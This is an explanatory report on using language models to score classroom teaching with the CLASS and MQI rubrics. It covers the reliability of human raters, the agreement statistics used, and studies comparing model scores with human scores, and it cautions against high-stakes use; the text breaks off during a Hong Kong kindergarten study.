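# Automated classroom observation with AI: safeguards needed before language models score teaching in high-stakes settings

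## How teaching is scored and what a language model adds

In classroom observation, a principal, coach, fellow teacher or researcher watches a teacher at work and rates the lesson against written criteria. These normally come from an observation instrument, which is a rubric with defined items and a rating scale. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, notes that US public schools rate all their teachers this way to help them develop and to evaluate them, even though trained experts' ratings are unreliable.

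Observation is slow and expensive because schools have to free up observers, train them and keep checking that they apply the rubric consistently. In automated classroom observation, software does some of that work. One program transcribes a recording of the lesson, and a language model (a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text) assigns rubric scores from the transcript. How much anyone can trust the scores depends partly on the rubric and the transcript, and partly on how the school uses the scores.

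### CLASS and MQI

The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) is an instrument for rating how teachers and students interact in any subject. Observers score narrow dimensions, which are grouped into broad domains. The pre-kindergarten version has ten dimensions in three domains. Emotional Support covers Positive Climate, Negative Climate, Teacher Sensitivity and Regard for Student Perspectives. Classroom Organization covers Behavior Management, Productivity and Instructional Learning Formats. Instructional Support covers Concept Development, Quality of Feedback and Language Modeling.

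According to *How Does CLASS® Work?*, from the publisher Teachstone, certified observers watch in cycles of 15 to 20 minutes and score every dimension from 1 to 7 after each one. A 1 or 2 means that supportive interactions were rare, brief or shallow, 3 to 5 means a mixture, and 6 or 7 means that interactions were consistently effective. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of human and AI scoring in Hong Kong kindergartens, gives four to seven cycles per classroom as typical, with scores averaged at the end, while the Tennessee Department of Education's *Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS®) Basic Overview* provides for three 20-minute cycles on a single day.

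The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) instrument covers only mathematics lessons. Its developers' slides, *Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI)* from the Harvard Graduate School of Education, list items under headings such as the richness of the mathematics, errors and imprecision, working with students, and student participation in reasoning. Raters watch recorded lessons in 7.5-minute segments and score most items as 1 (low), 2 (mid) or 3 (high).

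Even a three-point scale can take a lot of judgment. The item "remediation of student errors and difficulties" concerns what a teacher does when students get the mathematics wrong. Under the rules in Harvard's training module for raters, *Working with Students and Mathematics*, a segment scores 3 when the teacher works at length on the source of a misconception, for instance by having a class consider what happens to an equation if they multiply only one side by x. Brief conceptual help or a long correction of a procedure scores 2. Telling a student that 15 is wrong and asking for the right answer scores 1. Less obviously, a segment in which no student has any difficulty also scores 1, and a passing warning about a common mistake scores 3, however short it is.

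### Coaching and personnel decisions

Formative use of a score or comment is meant only to help the teacher improve. For example, a coach and a teacher might use a low rating for Quality of Feedback to plan next week's questions. Use is high-stakes when the score counts toward a decision about the teacher's pay, tenure, contract or dismissal.

In a 2025 article in the education magazine Kappan, Catherine Gross, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and two colleagues discussed the three observation models that US schools use most, including the Danielson Framework for Teaching. Teachers with consistently high scores may get a raise, a bonus, tenure or a renewed contract. Those with consistently low scores may face a pay cut, a transfer, compulsory training, loss of tenure or dismissal.

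The same rubric can serve both purposes. Researchers designed MQI to measure lessons for research, and Harvard CEPR's *Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) Coaching* describes its later use in coaching. In their slides, the developers also suggest using it for professional development, for an extra check on teachers whose students gain little on tests, and for pre-tenure decisions, though they put "?!" after the last of these.

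### The NCTE lessons

Much of the research on automated scoring uses one collection of recordings, the fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons that the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) filmed between 2010 and 2013. *National Center for Teacher Effectiveness Main Study* (Kane, Hill and Staiger, 2022) describes a sample of about 50 schools and 300 classrooms in four US districts. The center already had relationships with those districts, and it recruited only schools whose principals would let it assign classes to teachers at random in the third year. The lessons are therefore not a random sample of American teaching, and they include no other subjects or age groups.

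Demszky and Hill (2022) released anonymized transcripts of 1,660 of the lessons, taught by 317 teachers, in *The NCTE Transcripts*. The average transcript has 5,733 words, 87.7% of them spoken by the teacher. The transcripts are linked to CLASS and MQI scores, surveys and test results. The scores came from 63 MQI raters and 19 CLASS raters who watched the videos. The language models in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) received only the transcripts, as in most work on these data.

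The collection also includes value-added measures, which are statistical estimates of how much more or less a teacher's students gained on tests than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. If a class was predicted to average 60 points and averaged 64, the extra 4 points count in the teacher's favor.

### One lesson, from microphone to report

The company that recorded the NCTE lessons used three cameras, a lapel microphone on the teacher and another microphone for student talk. A lapel microphone records its wearer clearly but picks up quiet talk at the back of the room poorly. Movement, facial expressions and work on the board can affect a score only if a camera records them and a later step uses the video.

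A professional transcriber or speech recognition software then produces the transcript. Professionals transcribed the NCTE lessons, and they marked "[Inaudible]" in 21% of student utterances and 4% of teacher utterances. *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024) also describes these transcripts as not verbatim. Engineers judge software by its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. Ten errors in a 50-word exchange give a rate of 20%. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites a test in which the average rate rose from 17% in clean recordings to 62% in noisy ones.

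Speech recognition software may also correct what people say. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes, cites research in which recognition systems replaced a language learner's incorrect form with the presumed correct one. That evidence concerns language learners, but a rater scoring "remediation of student errors" from a transcript needs the errors to be in it. Even a transcript with every word right leaves out tone. *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (Wang and Demszky, 2023) quotes a teacher telling a child, "Nice and loud so we can hear you," which could be warm or weary depending on how the teacher said it.

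The system must then identify who spoke each utterance. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.3% accuracy in distinguishing teachers from students in eight mathematics classrooms, but only 50.3% in identifying individual students. Students' turns averaged 1.73 seconds, compared with 10.12 for teachers, which left little of each student's voice to match, and in one class only half the students had consented to audio recording. Such a system can estimate how much students talk, but it cannot reliably identify whether a few children did all the talking or which children never spoke. Filtering the audio to keep only the teacher's voice can also make transcripts less accurate. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), automatic filtering raised the word error rate for teachers in English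 recordings from 16.0% to 21.3% because it also removed some of the teachers' speech.

CLASS scores in the NCTE data apply to 15-minute segments and MQI scores to 7.5-minute segments, so researchers have to divide each transcript to match. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) points out that the NCTE transcripts lack usable timestamps. Wang and Demszky therefore split each transcript into segments with equal numbers of utterances, so a lesson with 300 utterances and three CLASS segments has 100 per segment. Five minutes of silent seatwork adds no utterances, which shifts the segment boundaries, and the model may receive different minutes of the lesson than the human rater watched.

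Generative models, which write text in reply to a prompt, can now score teaching. Wang and Demszky gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, one segment with every line marked as teacher or student and a short summary of one rubric item, and asked it for a score. In one variant they added a sentence each on low, middle and high ratings, and in another they had the model reason before answering. They had to condense the rater manuals to fit the space available. By August 2025, Fong and colleagues could give GPT-5 the CLASS manual itself. They then ran four practice rounds. Each round had two transcripts that people had already scored and two for the model to score, after which they gave it the human scores and notes.

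The alternative is an encoder model, which represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers and learns from human ratings to predict scores. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) encoded each sentence this way, then trained a network on the NCTE ratings to predict 25 items at once, 12 from CLASS and 13 from MQI. The items share all but the final layers of the network. Such a model needs many rated lessons to train on, and it gives a score without a written reason. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares the two approaches on the Quality of Feedback dimension of CLASS. Comparisons do not always give both kinds of model the same input. In *All that Glitters*, the GPT models received text with speaker labels and few inaudible passages, while the encoders received text without speaker labels and with every transcriber's note replaced by "[inaudible]".

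Gaps in a transcript can mislead a model as well as hide what was said. Wang and Demszky noticed that ChatGPT read the "[inaudible]" marker as a classroom event. When a student's answer was inaudible, the model suggested that the student might feel ignored. They therefore used only transcripts in which fewer than 10% of student contributions had the marker, so their lessons were easier to hear than most. Under Harvard's training module, human raters scoring a neighboring MQI item leave out an inaudible remark unless there is good evidence of what the student said, such as the teacher repeating it.

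Some newer systems process images as well as words. *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a science clip in which students raise their hands to offer ideas. Models given only the transcript mistook the clip for a lecture. Transcripts also omit whiteboard drawings and gestures toward them. Adding video frames, however, did not help every model.

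After scoring, the system averages the segment scores. Suppose the eight segments of the fractions lesson score 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 for remediation. The mean is 1.25. A lesson with six 1s and two 2s has the same mean, so the average doesn't distinguish one excellent episode from two middling ones.

Finally, the teacher or principal gets a report. It may contain scores, counts of how often the teacher took up a student's idea, or highlights and suggestions. Wang and Demszky had ChatGPT attach line numbers to its comments so a reader can check them against the transcript. A reader can't check a score alone this way, and a 4.3 looks equally reliable whether the transcript caught nearly all the student talk or four-fifths of it.

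### Reliability, correlation and weighted kappa

Reliability is how consistent a teacher's score would be across raters, lessons and days. Suppose scores from single observations across a district have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.4 comes from lasting differences between teachers and 0.6 from the particular rater, lesson and day. The reliability of one observation is then 0.4. Averaging four observations, each by a different rater on a different day, reduces the second part to 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 and raises reliability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. Running a model four times on one transcript does not bring the same gain, because all four scores come from the same lesson.

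Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a trained rater scores one lesson from each of four teachers and gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, while a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is two points too low every time. That error may do no harm when the scores are used to choose which lesson to discuss with a coach. But if a contract requires a score of at least 3, all four teachers pass on the human scores and two fail on the model's.

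Weighted kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves and corrects for luck:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The common quadratic version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. Kappa also corrects for chance, which matters because MQI scores are unevenly distributed. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024) describes their distribution across 9,886 segments as highly imbalanced. If a rater gives eight segments a 1 and two a 2, and a model gives all ten a 1, they agree 80% of the time. But shuffling the model's scores among the segments would not change that agreement, so observed and chance disagreement are equal and kappa is 0. If the model instead correctly identifies one of the two 2s and gives the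 other nine segments a 1, observed disagreement is 1, chance disagreement is 2.6, and kappa is about 0.62.

Kappa can also be misleadingly high when researchers pool several dimensions. Suppose human raters give two teachers 5 and 6 on Behavior Management and 2 and 3 on Concept Development, while the model gives them 6 and 5, then 3 and 2. The model ranks the teachers in the wrong order on both dimensions, but the pooled quadratic weighted kappa is 0.8 because the model correctly scores both teachers higher on Behavior Management than on Concept Development. Fong and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 across the CLASS dimensions but statistically significant correlations on only four of the ten.

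### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, two programs that count how often a teacher says "because" will agree exactly, but their counts don't measure whether the teacher's explanations made sense.

Validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of an instrument or model. For example, a 1 for remediation supports the conclusion that no substantial remediation took place in those minutes, but not that the teacher handles errors badly, because there may have been no errors to handle.

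The consequences of a mistake matter as much as its frequency. Suppose a district uses a score to find the 10 teachers in 100 who most need help, and 6 of the 10 it selects belong on the list. Using that list to assign coaching is easy to defend, because the other four teachers only get attention they needed less than others did, and they can check the comments against what happened and ignore them. Using it to dismiss teachers is harder to defend, because four people would lose their jobs by mistake.

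Gross and her colleagues found very little research on the validity of the three leading US models, even with human observers, and they urge caution wherever careers are at stake. Fong and colleagues similarly consider AI scores suitable for teachers to reflect on but not for high-stakes evaluation. A district that wanted to use AI scores for high-stakes evaluation would need evidence to support that use, including evidence that the scores fall on the right side of the district's cutoff.

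## How reliable and fair human observers are

The quality of human scoring matters for two reasons. Developers train encoder models on human scores and check generative models against them, and a district that bought the software would cut back on human observers. If two trained raters often disagree about the same lesson, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the model scores accurately.

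### More lessons or more observers

The best-known evidence comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a three-year, Gates Foundation-funded study of about 3,000 volunteer teachers. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) describes a part of the project in which 129 school staff in Hillsborough County, Florida, scored videos of 67 teachers. The observers were 53 principals and assistant principals and 76 peer observers, who were teachers on leave from their classrooms. Each scored 24 lessons on the district's version of the Danielson Framework.

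According to the MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013), a score from one lesson observed by the teacher's own administrator had a reliability of 0.51. Reliability rose to 0.58 if the same administrator scored a second lesson, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school scored it. The gain from a second observation was therefore more than twice as large when a different administrator did the scoring.

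An observer who returns for a second lesson brings the same opinions. Ho and Kane found that when observers formed a good or bad impression of a teacher in the first several videos, the impression tended to linger. One way to address this is to have more people make shorter visits. Scores from the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60% as reliable as scores from the whole lesson and took a third of the observer's time. Combining one full observation by an administrator with 15-minute observations by three peers gave a reliability of 0.67. The MET project still advised at least one or two full-length observations, because some parts of the rubric often didn't come up in the first 15 minutes.

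Observers rarely used the top or bottom category of the four-point scale. Administrators scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peers did, although they ranked the teachers in much the same order. When most scores fall in two categories, an extra 0.2 points can matter a lot to a teacher near a cutoff. These observers were scoring videos for researchers, and a principal who has to work with the teacher the next day may be more generous.

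### Generalizability theory

A single reliability figure doesn't show a district whether to pay for more lessons or more raters. Generalizability theory does, by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, applied it to MQI. Nine raters scored the same 24 lessons, three from each of eight middle school teachers. For the average of the five items on the richness of the mathematics, the variation divided like this:

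- lasting differences between teachers (T): 42.5%
- differences between lessons by the same teacher (L): 10.5%
- some raters being harsher than others with everyone (R): 6.2%
- particular raters being harsher or kinder to particular teachers (TR): 7.8%
- everything else, including disagreements about particular lessons (E): 33.0%

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between teachers when only their ranking matters:

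coefficient = T / (T + L/lessons + TR/raters + E/(lessons × raters))

With one lesson and one rater, the coefficient is 42.5 / (42.5 + 10.5 + 7.8 + 33.0), or 0.45. In a decision study, researchers change the number of lessons or raters in the formula to predict the coefficient for a different schedule. Four lessons with one rater give 0.69, and three lessons with two raters give 0.77. More raters reduce TR (the 7.8 term), but more lessons don't, so even if one rater watched every lesson a teacher gave all year, the coefficient could not rise above 42.5 / (42.5 + 7.8), or about 0.84.

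The formula omits R because a rater who is equally harsh with everyone doesn't change the ranking. Omitting it is valid only if the same raters score all the teachers. In many districts each principal scores the staff of one school, and Hill and colleagues point out that two teachers with the same score in different schools may not teach equally well.

R also matters when a district compares scores with a fixed cutoff, because a harsh rater can push a teacher's score below it. The dependability coefficient, which is used for such comparisons, adds R divided by the number of raters to the denominator. For the items on student participation, three lessons with two raters gave a coefficient of 0.81 for ranking teachers but only 0.60 for judging them against a fixed standard.

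Many districts report the percentage of scores on which raters agree and treat 80% as good enough. Hill and colleagues found that this percentage can be badly misleading. Their raters agreed 85% of the time about major mathematical errors, probably because such errors were rare and both raters usually recorded none. Differences between teachers accounted for only 13% of the variation in scores on that item. Raters agreed just 55% of the time on mathematical language, yet differences between teachers accounted for over 40% of the variation.

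### Trained raters in the NCTE data

Hill and her colleagues studied only eight teachers and chose them to differ in mathematical knowledge, which probably made T larger than it would be in an ordinary district. The NCTE project had a far larger sample. It recruited MQI raters for their background in mathematics, required them to pass a certification exam and held calibration meetings every two weeks.

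Hardy found that the correlation between two raters scoring the same lesson ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47 across the 13 MQI items. The generalizability coefficients were lower, from 0.03 to 0.25. His full model also accounts separately for variation between segments of a lesson, because a teacher may explain an idea well in the first ten minutes and then set silent practice.

The table gives five of the items. The last column applies the decision-study arithmetic to Hardy's coefficients, assuming every observation has a new lesson and a new rater.

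| MQI item | Correlation between two raters | Generalizability coefficient | Observations needed to reach 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing generalizations | 0.19 | 0.03 | about 60 |
| Teacher explanations | 0.27 | 0.15 | 11 |
| Remediation of student errors | 0.32 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Multiple solution methods | 0.47 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Student explanations | 0.39 | 0.25 | 6 |

The two statistics differ because raters can agree about a lesson without learning much about the teacher. The item on multiple solution methods has the highest correlation of the 13, presumably because raters can fairly easily notice when a class solves a problem in two ways. But whether a class does this depends heavily on the day's topic, so the item's coefficient is only 0.13. Raters agree less about student explanations, but that item distinguishes between teachers better than any other.

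Adding observations improves the reliability of scores for remediation of student errors only slowly. The teacher accounts for 0.13 of the total variation in these scores, and everything else accounts for 0.87. If each observation uses a new lesson and a new rater, averaging divides the 0.87 by the number of observations. Reliability is then 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87/4), or about 0.37, with four observations, and 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87/10), or about 0.60, with ten.

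Suppose a district with 100 teachers wants to find the 10 who are weakest at handling errors, and that scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing 10 teachers at random would find one of them on average. Choosing the 10 lowest scorers would find two or three after one observation, four after four observations and five after ten.

Districts usually average several items before making a decision, which seems to help, judging by the 0.45 for the richness items. But coaching often depends on single items. A coach who tells a teacher after one visit to work on responding to errors may be reacting mostly to that day's lesson.

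### Observers outside research projects

Most reliability studies use raters whom researchers trained and checked. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero, 2026) summarizes 15 earlier studies, nearly all from the United States. The median reliability of a single observation was 0.38, and about three-quarters of the estimates were below 0.50.

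They then analyzed scores for 100 teachers in an Argentine program that places graduates in hard-to-staff schools. Coaches and fellow trainees observed them after a one-hour training session and some group practice. A single observation had an average coefficient of 0.39, almost the same as in the research projects. But the coefficient for two observations ranged from 0 to 0.75, depending on how observers were assigned. In the least precise arrangement, a teacher who scored 3 on the five-point scale had a 95% confidence interval from 2.33 to 3.67.

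The 0.75 came from teachers whose two lessons had the same peer observer. When a different peer watched each lesson, the coefficient was 0 in one year and 0.51 in the other. A simple explanation for this apparent reversal of the Hillsborough result is that a peer who scores both of one teacher's lessons, and nobody else's, is equally harsh or lenient both times. The calculation can't separate the peer's opinion from the teacher's skill, so it counts both as skill. The program also did not assign observers at random, and Ganimian and colleagues found no clear evidence for the other explanations they considered.

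The same problem can arise when testing a language model. If one model scores all of a teacher's lessons and misreads that teacher's style every time, its scores will look consistent.

### Who observes and who is in the class

Some people suspect principals of favoring or punishing particular staff. *Classroom Observations*, from the American Institutes for Research, describes a Brookings Institution report in which scores from observers outside the school predicted teachers' value-added scores the following year better than scores from the school's own administrators did. The Brookings report attributed this to bias among principals. The MET project had concluded from its similar rankings that personal bias was not swaying administrators. The settings may partly explain the difference, since the MET project's Hillsborough administrators were scoring videos for a study.

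The students in the room also affect the score. Research on Chicago teachers compared the same teachers' ratings in the same schools from year to year as their classes changed. This design removes the effect of anything about a teacher that stays constant, such as general skill or a reputation with the principal. Having a class that was one standard deviation more favorable, on an index combining students' earlier achievement and behavior, raised observation scores by 0.07 standard deviations and students' own ratings of the teacher by 0.13.

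An effect of 0.07 would move an average teacher from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. That is minor for a single year, but schools don't assign classes at random, and a teacher who gets the difficult class every year receives the same small penalty each time. Students' test scores, grades and attendance had the most influence on observers' ratings. Students' race and income had no consistent effect, although adjusting for the make-up of classes raised Black teachers' rankings by about 8 percentile points.

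Teachers' ratings improved but their measured effect on student growth did not, so the researchers suspect that observers were giving teachers credit for their students. Alternatively, a calmer class may let a teacher lead a better discussion without changing test results. Either way, two equally skilled teachers with different students would get different scores.

Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and five colleagues found a related problem in their 2025 review of research on the Danielson, Marzano and TAP observation models. Three of them, writing with Catherine Gross in Kappan, explain that a teacher with more students who have special learning needs is likely to score lower than an equally effective colleague with fewer. The Chicago researchers found no consistent effect of special education on observers' ratings. This may be because they compared each teacher only with herself, while comparisons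 between different teachers can pick up other differences between them and their schools.

The review also discusses teachers in early elementary grades, elective subjects and advanced courses. Rubrics are often generic, and the observer may not know what good teaching in a ceramics or calculus class involves.

Observing more lessons doesn't remove the effect of the class on a teacher's score if all the lessons come from one class in one year. Because that effect is the same in every lesson, the generalizability coefficient counts it as a lasting difference between teachers, and scores can be reliable even when they are unfair.

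### Observation scores and what students learned

Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, compared three observation systems. They collected videos of 30 fourth-grade mathematics lessons by advanced teacher candidates in Texas, who were supposed to test their students just before and after the lesson. They randomly assigned 18 experienced raters to the systems, six to each.

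Texas uses two of the systems, T-TESS and TAP, in decisions about certification, employment and pay. In both, raters score each item from 1 to 5 and must interpret words such as "effectively". The third system, RATE, has six items, and raters count how often certain behaviors occur. They also compare their scores in pairs and can revise them.

T-TESS scores had a correlation of −0.05 with students' gains that day, TAP scores −0.04, and RATE scores 0.29. T-TESS and TAP scores agreed well with each other (0.79), so they were measuring something in common, but it had no visible connection with how much the students learned.

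This is weak evidence that RATE is better. Test results were missing for eight of the 30 lessons, and none of the three correlations was statistically significant. With 22 lessons, the 95% confidence interval around 0.29 runs from about −0.15 to 0.63, which overlaps heavily with the other two intervals. Strong and his co-author John Gargani developed RATE themselves. Gains on one short test are also a noisy measure of teaching, which would lower the correlation for any system.

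The evidence for T-TESS and TAP is not strong either. Strong and colleagues found no published data on whether either system predicts teachers' effectiveness or whether its raters agree, even though both systems affect teachers' careers. They doubt that T-TESS, TAP or RATE is good enough for high-stakes use. The review of the Danielson, Marzano and TAP models likewise found only weak relationships between observation scores and value-added measures.

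The MET project had a more encouraging result. It combined observations, student surveys and earlier achievement gains into one measure, then randomly assigned classes to teachers the following year. On average, students learned more with groups of teachers who had higher ratings, by about the amount predicted. Within every group, though, some teachers did better than predicted and some did worse, which matters when a district uses the ratings to decide whether to dismiss an individual teacher.

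### The case for automation and the case against high-stakes use

One conclusion from this evidence is that schools should automate classroom observation. The biggest practical obstacle to reliable scores is the cost of sending people into classrooms, and software could score a lesson a week for every teacher. Scoring that many lessons would almost eliminate the effect of lesson-to-lesson variation on a teacher's score. If one model scored every school in a district, scores would also no longer depend on how strict each teacher's principal was. Human observers set a low standard in the NCTE data, so a model might not have to be very good to match them.

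One could instead conclude that if trained experts can't score teaching well enough to justify a dismissal, nobody should dismiss teachers based on such scores, whether a person or a program produced them. A model that learns from human ratings can also learn to give higher scores to teachers whose classes are easier to teach, and it would then do so in every lesson it scored.

Unreliable human scores also make a model hard to check. Even a model that measured a teacher's lasting skill at remediation perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.36 (the square root of 0.13) with a single human rating, because most of the variation in human ratings comes from other things. A low correlation with human raters therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad, and a higher one may only mean that the model picked up the same irrelevant features of a lesson that influenced the raters.

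Supporters of high-stakes observation can fairly argue that districts have to decide about contracts and tenure somehow. Strong and colleagues agree and say that evidence is a better basis than intuition. They also cite a $575 million program that put the MET project's ideas into practice. After six years, its evaluators found that the districts had used the new measures in various personnel decisions but had not reached the program's goals for student achievement or graduation.

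The case for automation is good where the problem is too few observations and mistakes do little harm, as in coaching. It is much weaker for decisions about pay and dismissal, where a district must also show that the scores reflect the teacher's own work, which scoring more lessons can't do. If principals' scores are too weak to justify ending a contract, proving that a model agrees with them doesn't help.

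## Comparisons of model scores with trained raters' scores

Researchers usually test an automated scorer on lessons that trained raters have already scored. Published results range from no relationship between the automated and human scores to closer agreement than two human raters reach with each other. Much of this variation comes from the researchers' choice of items, model setup and statistic.

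### ChatGPT in 2023

Wang and Demszky drew 100 segments from the NCTE transcripts and had GPT-3.5 score them on three CLASS items and four MQI items. With the simplest prompt, the correlation with human scores was 0.35 for Behavior Management and 0.17 for students' mathematical questioning and reasoning. For the other five items, it was between −0.01 and 0.05, about what random scores would give.

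More guidance didn't reliably help. When the prompt also described low, middle and high ratings, the correlation for Behavior Management fell to 0.23. When the model had to give its reasoning before the score, the correlation fell to 0.07.

The model also gave similar scores to different lessons. On most MQI items it usually chose 2 out of 3, and on remediation of student errors it usually chose 3, a score human raters seldom give. Wang and Demszky concluded that the scores depended on the wording of the item rather than the evidence in the transcript.

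They also tested ChatGPT as a coach by having it identify good moments and missed opportunities in each segment. Two experienced mathematics teachers judged a sample of about 500 of these comments. On the CLASS items, they rated 22% of the comments as unfaithful to the transcript, 35% as irrelevant to the item and 51% as offering no insight beyond restating what happened. The MQI comments were worse, at 29%, 55% and 71%. In one example, a teacher told the class, "We're doing something different now," and asked for everyone's attention. ChatGPT listed this as poor behavior management, saying the teacher had changed the topic without explanation.

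Finally, the model suggested ways to get students to reason more. The two teachers judged 36 suggestions and found most of them relevant and practical, but 82% of the 36 recommended something the teacher was already doing at that point in the lesson. This may be partly because the prompt asked for five suggestions per segment, however much reasoning the students were already doing. Wang and Demszky's own explanation is that few examples of real coaching feedback are public, so the model had probably seen almost none in training.

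### Judging one utterance at a time

Later in 2023, a second team got better results by having the model judge single utterances instead of assigning CLASS scores. In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) used recordings of toddler and pre-kindergarten classes. For each utterance, such as "What animal roars?", they asked Llama 2, Meta's model, 11 yes-or-no questions based on the CLASS manual, such as whether the sentence would "promote analysis and reasoning". They then added up the model's confidence in its yes answers over the 15-minute session and used a regression fitted to human scores to convert the totals into a CLASS score.

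For comparison they built a much simpler program, which counted how often each of 300 common words and phrases occurred, along with question marks and the total number of words. These were the correlations with human scores for Instructional Support, the domain that covers how teachers develop children's thinking and language:

| Method | Pre-kindergarten (561 sessions) | Toddler (172 sessions) |
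|---|---|---|
| Number of questions only | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Word and phrase counts | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 and counts together | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| One human rater against the others | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The best method came close to the level of agreement between human raters in pre-kindergarten classes and matched it in toddler rooms. But counting words did almost as well as the best method in pre-kindergarten and equally well in the toddler rooms, where counting questions alone achieved most of that agreement. Good teachers of small children tend to talk with them more and ask more questions, so these counts partly reflect teaching quality. But a count doesn't distinguish questions that make a child think from those that don't, and a teacher whose pay depended on the score could raise it by asking more of either kind.

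The questions written for one dimension also predicted that dimension no better than questions written for other dimensions did. In pre-kindergarten, the Quality of Feedback questions correlated at 0.19 with human scores for Quality of Feedback, while the Language Modeling questions correlated at 0.31 with those same scores. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch suggest that the dimensions overlap or that the human scores were too noisy to show a difference. Either way, the result gives a coach little reason to trust a report that a teacher is strong on one of these dimensions and weak on another.

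### Models trained on rated lessons

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*, Xu, Liu and colleagues instead trained language models on human ratings of two very different sets of recordings. In the first, trainee teachers spent five minutes in a simulator talking through how to make sense of a word problem. The second was the NCTE lessons.

The models did very well in the simulator. For whether the trainee stated the goal of the exercise, the correlation with human scores was 0.83, and for whether the trainee stopped short of solving the problem it was 0.90. Pairs of human raters reached 0.79 and 0.78 on the same items. In real classrooms the correlations were much lower:

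- mathematical language: 0.42
- students' explanations: 0.35
- remediation of student errors: 0.28
- imprecise language or notation: 0.20

Xu and colleagues explain the order by how much a rater has to infer. A rater can tell from the words themselves that a teacher uses mathematical terms densely, but has to know a term's precise usage to notice that a teacher used it loosely. The simulator results only partly fit this explanation, because the models also matched the human raters on the harder items. The simulator recordings were short, clean and of one person doing a set task, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

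These classroom figures are only slightly below those for human raters. In Hardy's earlier analysis of the NCTE ratings, two people's scores for the same lesson had a correlation of 0.32 on remediation and 0.39 on students' explanations. The models' figures may be inflated, though, because Xu and colleagues divided the NCTE segments at random between training and testing, so parts of the same lesson could appear in both. A model can then do better on the test by recognizing a teacher's way of speaking or the day's topic.

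Hardy reported the strongest results on these data in October 2025. He compared five encoder models that differed in how they turned the teacher's sentences into numbers. Three had correlations above 0.65 with human scores on CLASS. On MQI, those three agreed with the human raters better than the raters agreed with one another on average. When he averaged scores over whole lessons, all five models would have ranked in the top quarter of human raters.

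Hardy calls this performance human-level and in places "super-human". For MQI the comparison is direct, because at least two people scored each lesson. For CLASS, as Hardy and Kim note, the NCTE project used one rater per observation, so the data contain no second human score that could provide a benchmark for the 0.65. That figure also summarizes all 12 items together, so it doesn't show how well the models did on any one. Hardy describes the work as a proof of concept that isn't ready for high-stakes use, and says that nobody should read it as an endorsement of general-purpose GPT models for the task.

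Bueno, Bühler and colleagues got a far weaker result from the same lessons in *From Scoring to Explanations* (June 2026). They trained eight encoder models on one CLASS dimension, Quality of Feedback, and tested them on classes that were not in the training data. The best model was off by an average of 0.96 points on the seven-point scale. Most of the human scores (81%) were 3, 4 or 5, and a program that gave every segment the same middling score would also have been off by 0.96.

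The trained models had in effect learned to predict middling scores. The best model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with 1.13 for the human scores, and it never predicted a 1 or a 7. Its correlation with the human scores was about 0.2, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and errors.

Bueno and colleagues also prompted nine openly available generative models, which used much more of the scale and made larger errors. All nine did worse than the constant guess. The best, Mistral Small, was off by 1.02 points on average, and its correlation, calculated the same way, is about 0.1. Bigger models weren't consistently better. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was off by 1.18 points and the largest by 1.67. Errors of this kind can come from scoring every lesson too high or too low, as well as from ranking lessons wrongly.

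The results of 0.2 and 0.65 are hard to reconcile. Bueno and colleagues tested one dimension on 15-minute segments from unfamiliar classes, while Hardy summarized a dozen items with a different statistic, so neither result refutes the other. A district choosing a product would still be wise to ask for results on each item, from teachers whose lessons were not used in training.

### GPT-5 in Hong Kong kindergartens

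The September 2026 study by Fong and colleagues tests the newest model in these comparisons and is one of the few to test a generative model on every dimension of CLASS. They chose 87 observations of 15 to 20 minutes from 38 classrooms in 30 of the 62 Hong Kong kindergartens where a project had filmed three- and four-year-olds' classes.

Eight people trained for two days with a certified CLASS trainer, then practiced on ten videos in two rounds, each followed by individual feedback and group discussion. Two of them, chosen at random, scored each remaining video, and the researchers averaged the two raters' scores. Other bilingual staff transcribed the recordings by hand, mostly in Chinese.

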